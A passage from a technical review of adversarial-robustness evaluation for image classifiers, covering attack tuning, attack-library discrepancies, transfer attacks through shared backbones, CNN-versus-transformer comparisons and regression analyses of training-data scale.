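Tuning lowered the measured robust accuracy of the 12 models by 1.9 to 3.9 points compared with the default settings. The best settings also varied by model. For the combination that most often came first on CIFAR-10, the best attack step size ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. An evaluator who copies attack settings from a paper about another model could easily overestimate robust accuracy by a few points.

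The tuned attack's advantage over APGD is less certain. It did better on 10 of the 12 models, but for each CIFAR-10 model that count uses the lowest of three test results. When only the combination that ranked first during tuning is used, the attack did better on seven models, tied on one and did worse on four. Mura and colleagues also compared it with single runs of APGD, not with the full AutoAttack, so their results do not show that the RobustBench scores are too high.

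A narrow lead under one attack is weak evidence that a model is more robust. In the two ImageNet rows at the bottom of the table, Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by three images in 1,000 under APGD but trails it by three under the tuned attack.

### Checking the attack software

Even a well-designed attack can fail because of its implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, December 2025) reports results from AttackBench, which tested 102 attacks on nine networks with the same limit on computation. AttackBench scores each attack by how close its robust accuracy curve comes to the lowest curve that all the attacks achieve together. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better at any perturbation budget.

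On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. AttackBench keeps the best perturbation from each run, so the difference cannot come from an attack returning its last image rather than its best. Cinà and colleagues attribute gaps like this to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed under certain conditions or mishandled class labels.

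A paper that reports using APGD should therefore name the library, its version and any settings changed from the default. Before attacking an unfamiliar checkpoint, an evaluator can run the software on a RobustBench model and compare the result with the leaderboard. If the full AutoAttack gives 65% robust accuracy on a model listed at 59%, the evaluator should fix the test before using it on anything else.

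### Transfer attacks through a shared backbone

Anyone who has the target's weights can use the attacks above. But many organisations fine-tune a public backbone and keep the resulting model private, so an attacker has the backbone but not the target. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studies how much the attacker gains from also knowing how the organisation fine-tuned the backbone.

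They trained 352 classifiers from 21 backbones on four datasets. Each classifier had either one or three new classification layers, and training updated either all the weights or only those layers. Each model in turn served as the target, and other models built on the same backbone served as surrogates, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. A surrogate could match the target in every respect or differ in dataset, type of fine-tuning, number of new layers or any combination of these.

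Not knowing whether training had updated all the target's weights weakened the attack most. Not knowing the dataset had the second-largest effect, and not knowing the number of new layers had the smallest. Transfer attacks were nearly as effective as white-box attacks when training had updated only the target's new layers. They were much less effective when it had updated all the weights, and matching the surrogates to the target's other settings hardly helped.

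Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no surrogate classifier and no knowledge of the fine-tuning. It uses only the backbone B, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and looks for a perturbation that moves this list as far as possible from the original:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; 1-\cos\big(B(x+\delta),\,B(x)\big)$$

The search starts from a random perturbation because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the original image. This attack beat almost all the surrogate attacks and often came close to white-box performance, regardless of how the target had been fine-tuned.

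A final test compared an attack that used only the backbone's weights with attacks that used surrogates matching the target's fine-tuning in everything except batch size. The backbone attack worked about as well on average, and sometimes better, so keeping the fine-tuning details secret gave these models little protection. Updating all the weights during fine-tuning gave some protection against the surrogate attacks, but that came from the training itself, not from secrecy.

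The final test is narrower than the paper's abstract implies, because it used only one type of backbone, a ResNet-50 trained without labels using SwAV. The paper also describes both sets of models as coming from the same backbone, so the surrogates that supposedly lacked the weights may have started from them. If so, the test does not fully separate the two kinds of knowledge.

The success rates also need careful interpretation, because they count every image the target misclassifies after the attack, even those it misclassified before. Averaged by backbone, the rates range from 48% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and from 25% to 50% on a dataset of flower photographs. The highest CIFAR-10 rates came from backbones trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures. These backbones may make poor classifiers, in which case many of the errors would have occurred without the attack.

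The comparison with query attacks is weak too. Arakelyan and colleagues allowed Square Attack only ten queries per image, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack, so they did not show that attacking through the backbone beats a query attack with a larger budget. Their backbones are mostly older networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, and their four datasets, which include CIFAR-100 and a collection of pet photographs, are small. The paper does not list any of the backbones as adversarially trained. The results are a good reason to include the backbone attack when testing a fine-tuned model, but they do not show how well it would work on a modern one.

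### Surrogates with adversarial training

A surrogate's own robustness can change the result of a transfer attack by a large amount. Awad and colleagues computed attacks on four small architectures and tried them on eight larger ones, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. They used 2,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

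| Source of the attack | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 13.2% | 26.6% |

The adversarially trained targets lose about four-fifths of their accuracy when the surrogates are also adversarially trained, but keep most of it when the surrogates are ordinary. An evaluator who used only ordinary surrogates would therefore overestimate the targets' robustness. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different models rely on the same meaningful parts of an image, such as an animal's head and legs, so a perturbation that disguises those parts fools many of them. Their maps of which pixels influenced the models' predictions are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

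The comparison is also confounded, because Awad and colleagues trained the adversarial versions themselves but downloaded the ordinary ones, whose training recipes may have differed in other ways. Such differences could explain the six-point gap between the two kinds of surrogate on ordinary targets, but they are less likely to explain the 35-point gap on adversarially trained targets.

Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern for robust targets at a budget of 4/255, where adversarially trained surrogates raised the attack success rate by an average of 6.42 points across attacks and targets. For one attack that combines several surrogates and uses queries to weight them, the success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

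Against a conventionally trained ResNet-50, however, Djilani and colleagues found the opposite of Awad and colleagues. Adversarially trained surrogates lowered the success rate by 35.19 points on average. The two studies used different attacks, budgets and targets, and neither isolated the cause. The strength of the adversarial training may partly explain the difference. Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates at a budget of only 2/255, while Djilani and colleagues chose a much more robust surrogate and suggest that mildly and highly robust models may behave differently.

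The target's construction also affects how well attacks transfer to it. Djilani and colleagues tested one model that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second under AutoAttack, yet several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against models with much simpler adversarial training. The researchers suspect that its ordinary half resembles the ordinary surrogates. An evaluator who does not know how a target was trained should therefore use both robust and ordinary surrogates, and count an image as robust only if the attacks from every surrogate fail.

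### What to report about the surrogates

Many papers are vague about what the attacker knows. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 attacks that do not use the target's weights. They classified the attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how much each answer reveals, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. They also considered whether the attacker has access to pretrained models. In one case, a published attack no longer beat an older one once the older attack could also use surrogate models.

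For a study of downloaded models, the report should give the following details for every surrogate:

- its source and exact version, and whether it shares a backbone or training data with the target
- whether it had adversarial training, and if so, the norm, budget and number of attack steps
- its learning rate, weight decay, batch size and stopping rule, with "unknown" where necessary
- its input pipeline, and whether the attack took account of the target's
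- how the researchers chose it, and how many other surrogates they tried

The learning rate belongs on the list because a difference in learning rate between the surrogates and the target may have contributed to the rank reversal between transfer and query attacks in Zimmer and Karame's experiments.

The selection of surrogates matters for the same reason as the selection of training runs. Suppose a study tries 20 surrogates and reports only the one with the highest success rate against the target, 30%. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot tell which surrogate to use, and might do no better than the average success rate across all 20. If that average is 12%, the study should report both figures.

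## Comparing architectures: retrain them or take them as released

A researcher who wants to know whether one architecture is more robust than another can retrain both under matched conditions or attack checkpoints that others released. Since 2021, large studies of both kinds have tested whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks (CNNs). Their results conflict, partly because the two methods address different questions.

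A CNN slides small filters across an image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and uses self-attention to combine information from all the patches at once.

### The claim from released checkpoints

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked public ImageNet checkpoints and concluded that transformers were more robust than CNNs. Their main tests used networks with ordinary training and very small ℓ∞ budgets. The smallest budget, 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, is about a sixteenth of the usual 4/255. These are some of the AutoAttack results at that budget, on 1,000 images:

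| Checkpoint | Type | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 14 million | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | Transformer | None | 76.7% | 59.8% |
| Swin-S | Transformer with local windows | None | 81.8% | 7.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CNN | None | 70.0% | 14.3% |
| SEResNet50 | CNN | None | 75.7% | 21.6% |
| ResNet50-swsl | CNN | 940 million | 81.2% | 8.1% |

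ViT-B/16 scores 25 points higher than ResNet-18, but it also has seven times as many parameters and was trained on 14 million extra images. Shao and colleagues argue that the extra images do not explain the gap, because CNNs with even more pretraining data scored no better than CNNs without any.

Other parts of the training could still be the reason. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The two versions of ViT-B/16 in the table have the same architecture but differ by 20 points, which is more than the 18 points between the weaker version and the best CNN. Swin-S, which limits self-attention to small windows of the image, scores below ResNet-18, although Shao and colleagues class it as a hybrid.

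As a mechanism, they propose that transformers rely less on fine detail. To test this, they split each perturbation into coarse and fine components. At a budget of 0.01, the coarse component alone left ViT-B/16 with 55.8% robust accuracy and a 50-layer ResNet with 59.0%. The fine component alone left them with 33.4% and 3.3%. This is good evidence about how the checkpoints differ, but it does not show whether self-attention or the training caused the difference.

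### Retraining a matched pair

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such comparisons set small CNNs against much larger transformers and ignored differences in training. They instead compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs, and the models reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

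Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, the ResNet's accuracy was 17.8% and DeiT-S's was 22.1%, a gap of about four points. The closest pair in the earlier study, a 50-layer ResNet and a version of DeiT-S that had also learned from a CNN's predictions, was 30 points apart at the same budget. At 4/255 both new models scored 0%, so Bai and colleagues turned to adversarial training, with a single attack step per update to save time.

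DeiT-S at first reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack, because the strong augmentations in its usual training recipe, combined with adversarial perturbations, made the training images too hard. These augmentations are RandAugment, which applies random transformations such as shearing; MixUp, which blends two images and their labels; and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Increasing the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs raised accuracy under the same attack to about 44%.

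The ResNet then trailed DeiT-S by nine points under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues closed the gap by changing the ResNet's activation function from ReLU to GELU, which DeiT-S already used:

| Model | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

The two functions are

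$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the slope of GELU changes smoothly. Following earlier research, Bai and colleagues attribute the improvement to this smoothness.

The match to within 0.01 points is partly luck. With 50,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of images alone. Each row also describes only one trained model. But the nine-point effect of the activation function is far too large to be sampling error.

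A second test used a patch attack, which covers up to a tenth of the image with four textured patches. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet only 19.7%. Retraining the ResNet with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment raised it to 52.4%. The gain from CutMix makes sense, because CutMix trains a network on images with a rectangle covered up.

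The ResNet's 52.4% is the best result from eight combinations of augmentations, while DeiT-S had only one. A fairer comparison uses the ResNet's score with the same three augmentations as DeiT-S, 48.6%. This reduces the ResNet's lead from 4.7 points to 0.9, but augmentation still accounts for all of the original 28-point deficit.

### What "the same training" can mean

Bai and colleagues describe their setup as unified, but in the adversarial experiments the two models still had different optimizers, learning-rate schedules and augmentation. They tried to exchange the recipes and could not make it work. The table shows robust accuracy under a 100-step attack. The CNN recipe uses stochastic gradient descent and light augmentation, and the transformer recipe uses the AdamW optimizer and strong augmentation:

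| Model | CNN recipe | Transformer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.3% | AdamW made training collapse; strong augmentation made it unstable |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.3% | Not reported |
| DeiT-S | 31.9% | 40.3% |

If both models use the CNN recipe, the ResNet with GELU wins by more than eight points. If both use the transformer recipe, DeiT-S wins because the standard ResNet cannot be trained with it. The two tie only when each uses the recipe that suits it. Each of these comparisons controls something, and none is the only correct way to define "the same training".

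Later descriptions of the study often omit this detail. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) credits it with "unifying all training hyperparameters, optimizers, and data-augmentation schedules". Bai and colleagues did use the full DeiT recipe for ordinary training of a ResNet-50, which reached 76.3% clean accuracy, but they tested that model on unusual images, not adversarial attacks.

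The abstract treats the GELU activation function as part of the transformer's training recipe, but it is arguably part of the architecture. The trained network still uses GELU to classify images, whereas the optimizer is used only in training. On that view, the experiment changed the CNN until it matched the transformer, and the original ResNet-50 really is nine points less robust.

The result is useful on either view. A network without self-attention matched one with it, so self-attention is not necessary for that level of robustness. But someone who has downloaded a ResNet-50 with ReLU cannot count on the higher score, because changing the activation function requires retraining the network.

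The tie also depends on how far the researchers tuned each model. They phased in DeiT-S's augmentation gradually and gave the ResNet a new activation function, and the scores happened to match. More work on either model could have broken the tie, and more work on DeiT-S soon did.

### The case for released models

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) reject the matched design. They argue that making two training procedures as similar as possible can damage one of the models, and that the result is of little use to practitioners, who want the best model that fits their computing limits. They therefore used released checkpoints with their standard recipes for nearly all their tests.

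They criticise Bai's team in particular for cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its usual techniques. The team's own figures support the criticism. With the full 300-epoch recipe, DeiT-S reached a clean accuracy of 79.9% and ResNet-50 78.1%. The original pair were therefore nearly equal in accuracy partly because the chosen schedule lowered the transformer's accuracy by three points and the CNN's by only one.

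Pinto and colleagues also object to matching models by their number of parameters. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have a little over 300 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 divides the image into smaller patches and needs about four times the computation. Matching models on either parameters or computation may leave a large difference in the other.

They tested accuracy on unusual images, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but did not run adversarial attacks. They found no clear winner between the best CNNs and the best transformers. This finding doesn't show which architecture better resists adversarial attacks, but their argument about method also applies to adversarial tests. Shao and colleagues make the same argument for those tests, writing that a shared setting "could be biased to some models as well".

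The argument is weaker for adversarial robustness, because a model at its best on clean images may be far from its best under attack. Most developers of ordinary checkpoints tuned them for clean accuracy. Comparing these checkpoints shows which one a practitioner should use today, as Goldblum and colleagues argued about backbones, but not which architecture would be more robust if its developers had aimed for robustness.

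### A lighter recipe

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) shows how much that difference in aim can matter. The team started with XCiT-S12, a transformer about the size of ResNet-50. Adversarial training with the usual transformer recipe gave it a robust accuracy of only 28.70% on ImageNet, seven points below the ResNet with GELU.

To find a better recipe, they trained 32 small models on 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then applied three changes to the full dataset, one after another:

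| Recipe | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 28.70% | |
| Increase the training budget ε gradually over ten epochs | 29.36% | 0.66 |
| Replace strong augmentation with light augmentation | 38.78% | 9.42 |
| Raise weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 | 41.78% | 3.00 |

The full recipe added 13.1 points to the transformer's score, mostly from the lighter augmentation, and moved it from seven points behind the ResNet to six points ahead. But the ResNet's score came from the earlier study, so only the transformer benefited from the new search.

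Debenedetti and colleagues present the result as a reason to switch from CNNs to transformers, but their own tests on other architectures make that hard to accept. ConvNeXt-T is a modern CNN that borrows several design choices from transformers, and PoolFormer-M12 replaces self-attention with simple averaging. The last two columns show clean accuracy after ordinary training with each recipe:

| Architecture | Robust accuracy, usual recipe | Robust accuracy, light recipe | Ordinary training, usual recipe | Ordinary training, light recipe |
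|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08% | 34.72% | 76.84% | 75.74% |
| DeiT-S | 32.70% | 37.90% | 74.61% | 73.38% |
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% | 41.78% | 80.53% | 78.96% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08% (collapsed) | 44.44% | 79.87% | 77.70% |

The light recipe exactly reverses the order of the four architectures under the usual recipe. A benchmark that trained all four with the usual recipe would rank the CNN last, but would rank it first if it used the light recipe instead. The light recipe differed slightly for PoolFormer, which kept the old weight decay because the higher value made it unstable.

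The last two columns are relevant to the argument for released models. For every architecture, the usual recipe gave higher clean accuracy in ordinary training but lower robust accuracy in adversarial training. A developer who tunes a recipe for clean images and then reuses it for adversarial training will therefore get lower robust accuracy than another recipe would give.

The experiment also casts doubt on one of the collapses that Bai's team reported. Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S with strong augmentation from the start and reached 32.70%. They suspect this worked because they increased the learning rate gradually over ten epochs instead of five. A collapse therefore does not prove that an architecture and a recipe are incompatible, since one poorly chosen setting may have caused it.

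The software library EasyRobust had released several robust transformers without a paper describing their training, so the researchers e-mailed the developers. They learned that the transformers had trained for 300 epochs, three times as long as the researchers' own models, and concluded that a direct comparison was not straightforward.

### How a shared recipe can change the winner

Even when two architectures train well under the same recipe, the winner can depend on which recipe it is. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, which have similar numbers of parameters and similar computing costs. In the versions shown here, both networks begin with a few small convolutional layers instead of cutting the image directly into patches. Each row adds one change to the recipe in the row above:

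| Shared recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Lead of the CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.6% | 34.4% | 3.2 |
| Start from a network trained on clean images | 42.2% | 44.3% | −2.1 |
| Add strong augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% | 3.5 |
| Train for 300 epochs | 49.5% | 48.1% | 1.4 |

The scores are robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 images, so the choice of images adds a standard error of at most about one point to each lead. The first three leads are probably real for these models, but the last is less certain.

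Strong augmentation improved the CNN by more than five points here, but in the experiments with the light recipe it made training collapse for the same architecture. The initial weights seem to explain the difference. Singh and colleagues started from a network already trained on clean images, and when they started from random weights instead, training with strong augmentation failed for them too.

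The convolutional layers at the start also affect the comparison. Without them, the CNN led under all four recipes, by 2.5 to 7.3 points. Adding them raised the final score of ViT-S from 44.0% to 48.1%, but that of ConvNeXt-T only from 48.6% to 49.5%. This small change, which both networks can adopt, thus improved the transformer by 4.1 points, more than the 1.4-point gap that remains. It also makes the comparison between architectures less clear, because the better transformer is now partly convolutional.

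The type of attack can also change which architecture performs better. Singh and colleagues trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations but tested the final models with ℓ2 attacks as well. Under the ℓ2 attacks, the transformer led by 50.4% to 48.4%.

### Tuning each architecture with an equal budget

One compromise is to search for a good recipe for each architecture separately and spend the same effort on both. In the notation used earlier, R(P, ψ) is the average robust accuracy of architecture P under recipe ψ. The three designs then estimate different quantities:

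| Design | Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoints | R(P, ψ_P) − R(Q, ψ_Q) | Which of the available models is more robust? |
| Shared recipe | R(P, ψ) − R(Q, ψ) | What does changing the architecture do under this recipe? |
| Equal tuning | Best R(P, ψ) found in n trials − best R(Q, ψ) found in n trials | Which architecture does better after a given amount of tuning? |

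Strictly, released checkpoints provide one run from each recipe, not the averages in the first row.

The number of trials has to be equal because the best of many trials tends to beat the best of a few. Suppose two architectures are equally good, and plausible recipes give both normally distributed robust accuracies with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of four trials then averages about 43.1%, and the best of 16 about 45.3%. A team that tries 16 recipes for its own architecture and four for the rival will, on average, report a lead of about two points that comes entirely from the extra trials.

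In such a study, the researchers first decide which settings to search for each architecture. The ranges can differ, because a range of learning rates that suits stochastic gradient descent may contain no good value for AdamW. Forcing the same range on both networks would bring back the handicap that tuning is meant to remove. The researchers then run n trials for each architecture, counting runs that collapse toward n, and choose the best recipe on validation images. Because the winning trial probably had some luck, they retrain each architecture with its best recipe from several new seeds and attack those models on separate test images.

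Researchers still have to decide whether to give each network the same number of trials or the same computing time, because a network that takes twice as long to train gets only half as many trials in the same time. Neither choice removes the advantage one network may have because other people spent years improving its default training recipe. Reporting the best score after 4, 8 and 16 trials helps readers see whether a network's lead depends on the number of trials.

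The main obstacle to retraining is the compute it requires. Debenedetti and colleagues needed 19.5 hours to train XCiT-S12 once on 64 Google TPU cores. Retraining two architectures of that size, with 16 tuning trials and three final runs each, would take about a month on the same hardware. Tuning on 100 classes, as they did, takes much less compute, but the best settings may not carry over to the full dataset. In their case, light augmentation helped on both datasets, but it gained 3.8 points on the small one and 9.4 on the full one.

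*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) optimises hyperparameters separately for each of 1,440 configurations, but it fine-tunes pretrained models rather than training from scratch. The configurations combine 40 pretrained backbones with 5 to 90 million parameters, six datasets with limited training data, two loss functions and three ways of fine-tuning. The paper criticises earlier benchmarks for using a single combination of hyperparameters throughout.

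CNNs pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best. This is the most useful of these results for someone who plans to fine-tune a public backbone on a small dataset, but it is weaker evidence about architecture. The backbones were used as released and had been pretrained differently, and tuning the fine-tuning stage does not remove those differences. The overall comparison covers clean accuracy and common corruptions such as blur, as well as adversarial attacks.

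### What the large benchmarks found

To limit training differences between architectures, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *RobustART*, retrained 49 architectures on ImageNet with the same augmentation, the same type of learning-rate schedule and at most 100 epochs. Without adversarial training, the transformers resisted attacks better than the CNNs did. But the optimizer still differed along with the architecture. They trained the CNNs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the transformers with AdamW, because transformers can fail to train with SGD.

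Tang and colleagues also tested AdamW on several CNNs. It usually made ResNets less robust, so the choice of optimizer probably does not explain why ResNets trailed the transformers. For one version of the small CNN MobileNetV3, however, AdamW raised robustness to a gradient attack from 11.4% to 21.6%. Some small CNNs might therefore have ranked higher with AdamW.

The shared recipe had a drawback for the transformers too. ViT-B/16 had 66.7% clean accuracy with it and 75.1% with a recipe designed for transformers. But its robustness (defined in the benchmark as one minus the attack success rate) to the worst of several attacks at a small budget was higher with the shared recipe, 22.3% against 18.7%. A recipe that lowers a model's clean accuracy can apparently make it more robust, so low clean accuracy is not enough to tell which way a comparison is biased.

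Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, object that aligned training left RobustART without the strongest models. Their own benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 models and combines released checkpoints with networks that they trained themselves. They ran adversarial training on two modern families of similar size, ConvNeXt and Swin, as well as on the older ViT design. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 images, with the number of parameters in brackets:

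| Size | ConvNeXt (CNN) | Swin (transformer) | ViT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54.3% (48M) | 55.6% (47M) | 43.7% (21M) |
| Base | 56.8% (84M) | 57.3% (84M) | 49.7% (83M) |
| Large | 60.1% (189M) | 62.3% (187M) | Not trained |

The three base-size networks have almost the same number of parameters. The two transformers differ by 7.6 points, but the better one beats the CNN by only 0.5 points. At the large size, Swin leads by 22 images out of 1,000. In tests by Mura and colleagues, a Swin-L and a ConvNeXt-L swapped ranks when the attack changed.

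Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that adversarial training works "much better" on transformers than on CNNs. In their results section, they describe CNNs as competitive "albeit slightly worse", which fits their numbers better. They also found that MixUp added more than five points to Swin-S's score and that more weight decay lowered it, nearly the opposite of what the light recipe did for XCiT-S12. Neither result can safely be generalized to all transformers.

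### Where the question stands

After adversarial training, the best modern transformers and CNNs of the same size are usually within a few points of each other in robustness. The broad claim from 2021 that transformers resist adversarial attacks better than CNNs no longer has good support. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, attributes many of the early claims to unfair comparisons between large, heavily pretrained transformers and smaller CNNs.

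The reverse claim does not have good support either. CNNs lead in some recent comparisons and transformers in others, and the winner can change with the initial weights, the first few layers or the type of attack. Most of this evidence comes from ImageNet models with fewer than 200 million parameters, so it may not apply to much larger networks.

Researchers also lack a tested explanation of what self-attention contributes. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that the comparisons are largely empirical and do not analyse how attention affects adversarial training. Without that analysis, a three-point lead under one training recipe gives little reason to expect the same lead under another.

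The type of network is therefore a poor guide for choosing between two robust checkpoints. To study the architecture itself, an evaluator can download pairs of models that one team trained with the same recipe, such as the ConvNeXt and ViT models from Singh and colleagues. Ideally, the evaluator would compare such pairs under several recipes.

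## Drawing conclusions from large collections of models

A researcher who cannot retrain models can test many released ones and adjust statistically for the differences between them. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 public ImageNet classifiers. They estimate that retraining them all on another dataset would take about 136 days of computing, even at ten hours per model. Statistical adjustment takes far less computing, but it works only for factors that somebody recorded and that vary separately from one another.

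### A study of 36 vision models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether models trained on more images are more robust. They collected 36 released models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and tested them on ImageNet classes with six categories of altered images:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
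- semi-transparent circles laid over the image
- semi-transparent patterns of nested polygons
- objects cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- common corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather, at five levels of severity
- paintings, sketches and other renditions of the same classes

Zimmerli and colleagues call these black-box attacks because none of them uses the model's weights, but none uses the model's outputs either. The attacks apply the same kinds of change to every model without searching for one that fools a particular model, so the evaluation is closer to a test of everyday image damage than to AutoAttack.

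The attack success rate here is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. Zimmerli and colleagues average it within each category and then across the six categories.

### Separating data from model size

Let S be the average attack success rate in percent, D the number of training images and N the number of parameters. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted three equations to the 36 models:

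$$S = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D$$

$$S = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

$$S = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N$$

When the equation includes only the number of training images, a tenfold increase in images is associated with a success rate 3.16 points lower. When the equation also includes model size, that difference shrinks to 0.46 points, while the figure for model size falls only from 13.39 to 12.53 points. Over the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the first equation predicts a drop of 13.5 points, and the second predicts a drop of 2.0 points for models of equal size.

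The coefficient for data shrinks because models trained on more data also tend to be larger. A standard formula gives the exact relationship for an ordinary regression. The slope from the short equation equals the slope from the long one, plus the effect of the omitted factor times its own slope on the included factor:

$$\underbrace{-3.16}_{\text{short}} = \underbrace{-0.46}_{\text{long}} + \underbrace{(-12.53)}_{\text{effect of size}} \times d$$

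Solving for d gives 0.215. Since both factors are on a logarithmic scale, ten times more data was associated with models about 10^0.215, or 1.6, times larger.

This figure is approximate because Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the combined equation using principal components, which replace the two factors with two uncorrelated mixtures of them. If they kept both components, the result is the same as an ordinary regression. As a check, regressing logged size on logged data for the 36 models they list gives a slope of 0.216, or a factor of 1.65, which agrees well.

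The two figures for data suit different questions. If we know only that one model had ten times more training data than another, we should expect a difference of about 3.16 points, because the first model is probably also larger. Someone who plans to train the same network on ten times more data needs the effect at a fixed model size, which the figure of 0.46 estimates only if nothing else that matters changed along with the data. Zimmerli and colleagues give no interval for this figure, so we cannot tell whether it differs from zero or from a much larger value.

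### What the equation leaves out

Two of the 36 models show how much variation the combined equation leaves unexplained. Both are versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with their captions, and both are listed with 427.6 million parameters and two billion training images. The equation therefore predicts a success rate of 25.2% for each, but the measured rates were 24.0% and 18.5%. The 5.5-point difference between them is more than twice what the equation attributes to the entire range of dataset sizes.

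The equation has no terms for the optimizer, augmentation, number of epochs, input resolution or distillation (training a model to imitate another model's outputs). Any of these could be a confounder, for example if developers with larger datasets also used stronger augmentation. Resolution would be easy to add because it appears in many of the model names, but many of the other values are unknown, and 36 models are too few to estimate the effects of many more factors reliably.

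Even the recorded factors are not quite comparable. A CLIP model's parameter count includes a second network that processes text. The ordinary classifier ViT-B/16 is listed with 88.3 million parameters, and the CLIP model of the same name with 149.6 million. This difference in counting lowers the predicted success rate by 2.9 points.

Across all the models, ten times more data went with a success rate 3.16 points lower. Adjusting for model size reduces this difference to 0.46 points, but adjusting for the source of the data increases it to about 4.4. For the source adjustment, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted separate lines for models trained on images collected automatically from the web and for the rest, and found the 4.4-point difference within each group. At the same dataset size, the web group's success rate was almost seven points higher. Web datasets are also among the largest, so combining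 the groups makes extra data look less useful. Zimmerli and colleagues do not report an equation with both adjustments.

One possible response is to run the regression with every plausible set of controls and report the average or spread of the estimates. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026), a paper on statistical methods in the social sciences, argues that regressions with different controls can estimate different quantities, in which case their average may not estimate any of them.

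Clean accuracy is a control that changes the question in this way. Models with higher clean accuracy usually do better on altered images too, so some researchers measure only the part that clean accuracy does not predict. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, use this measure, known as effective robustness. If β is the curve that predicts accuracy on altered images from clean accuracy among ordinary ImageNet models, a new model has an effective robustness of

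$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{altered}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

In earlier experiments, training on a random subset of a dataset changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. More images of the same kind can therefore raise accuracy on altered images while leaving effective robustness unchanged. A regression would show a benefit from the extra images only if it did not control for clean accuracy.

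### What the study can say about training objectives

Zimmerli and colleagues draw different conclusions about training objectives in different parts of their paper. In the abstract, they list training objectives among the factors that play "a more decisive role than raw scale", but in the conclusion they write that the training paradigm "has a limited effect on robustness".

They divide the models into three groups. Supervised models learn from labelled images, contrastive models from matching images with text, and self-supervised models from images without labels. The table compares each group's average success rate with the rate that the combined equation gives for the sizes and datasets in their list:

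| Training objective | Models | Predicted from size and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9 | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| Contrastive | 16 | 26.4% | 27.9% |
| Self-supervised | 11 | 31.0% | 28.4% |

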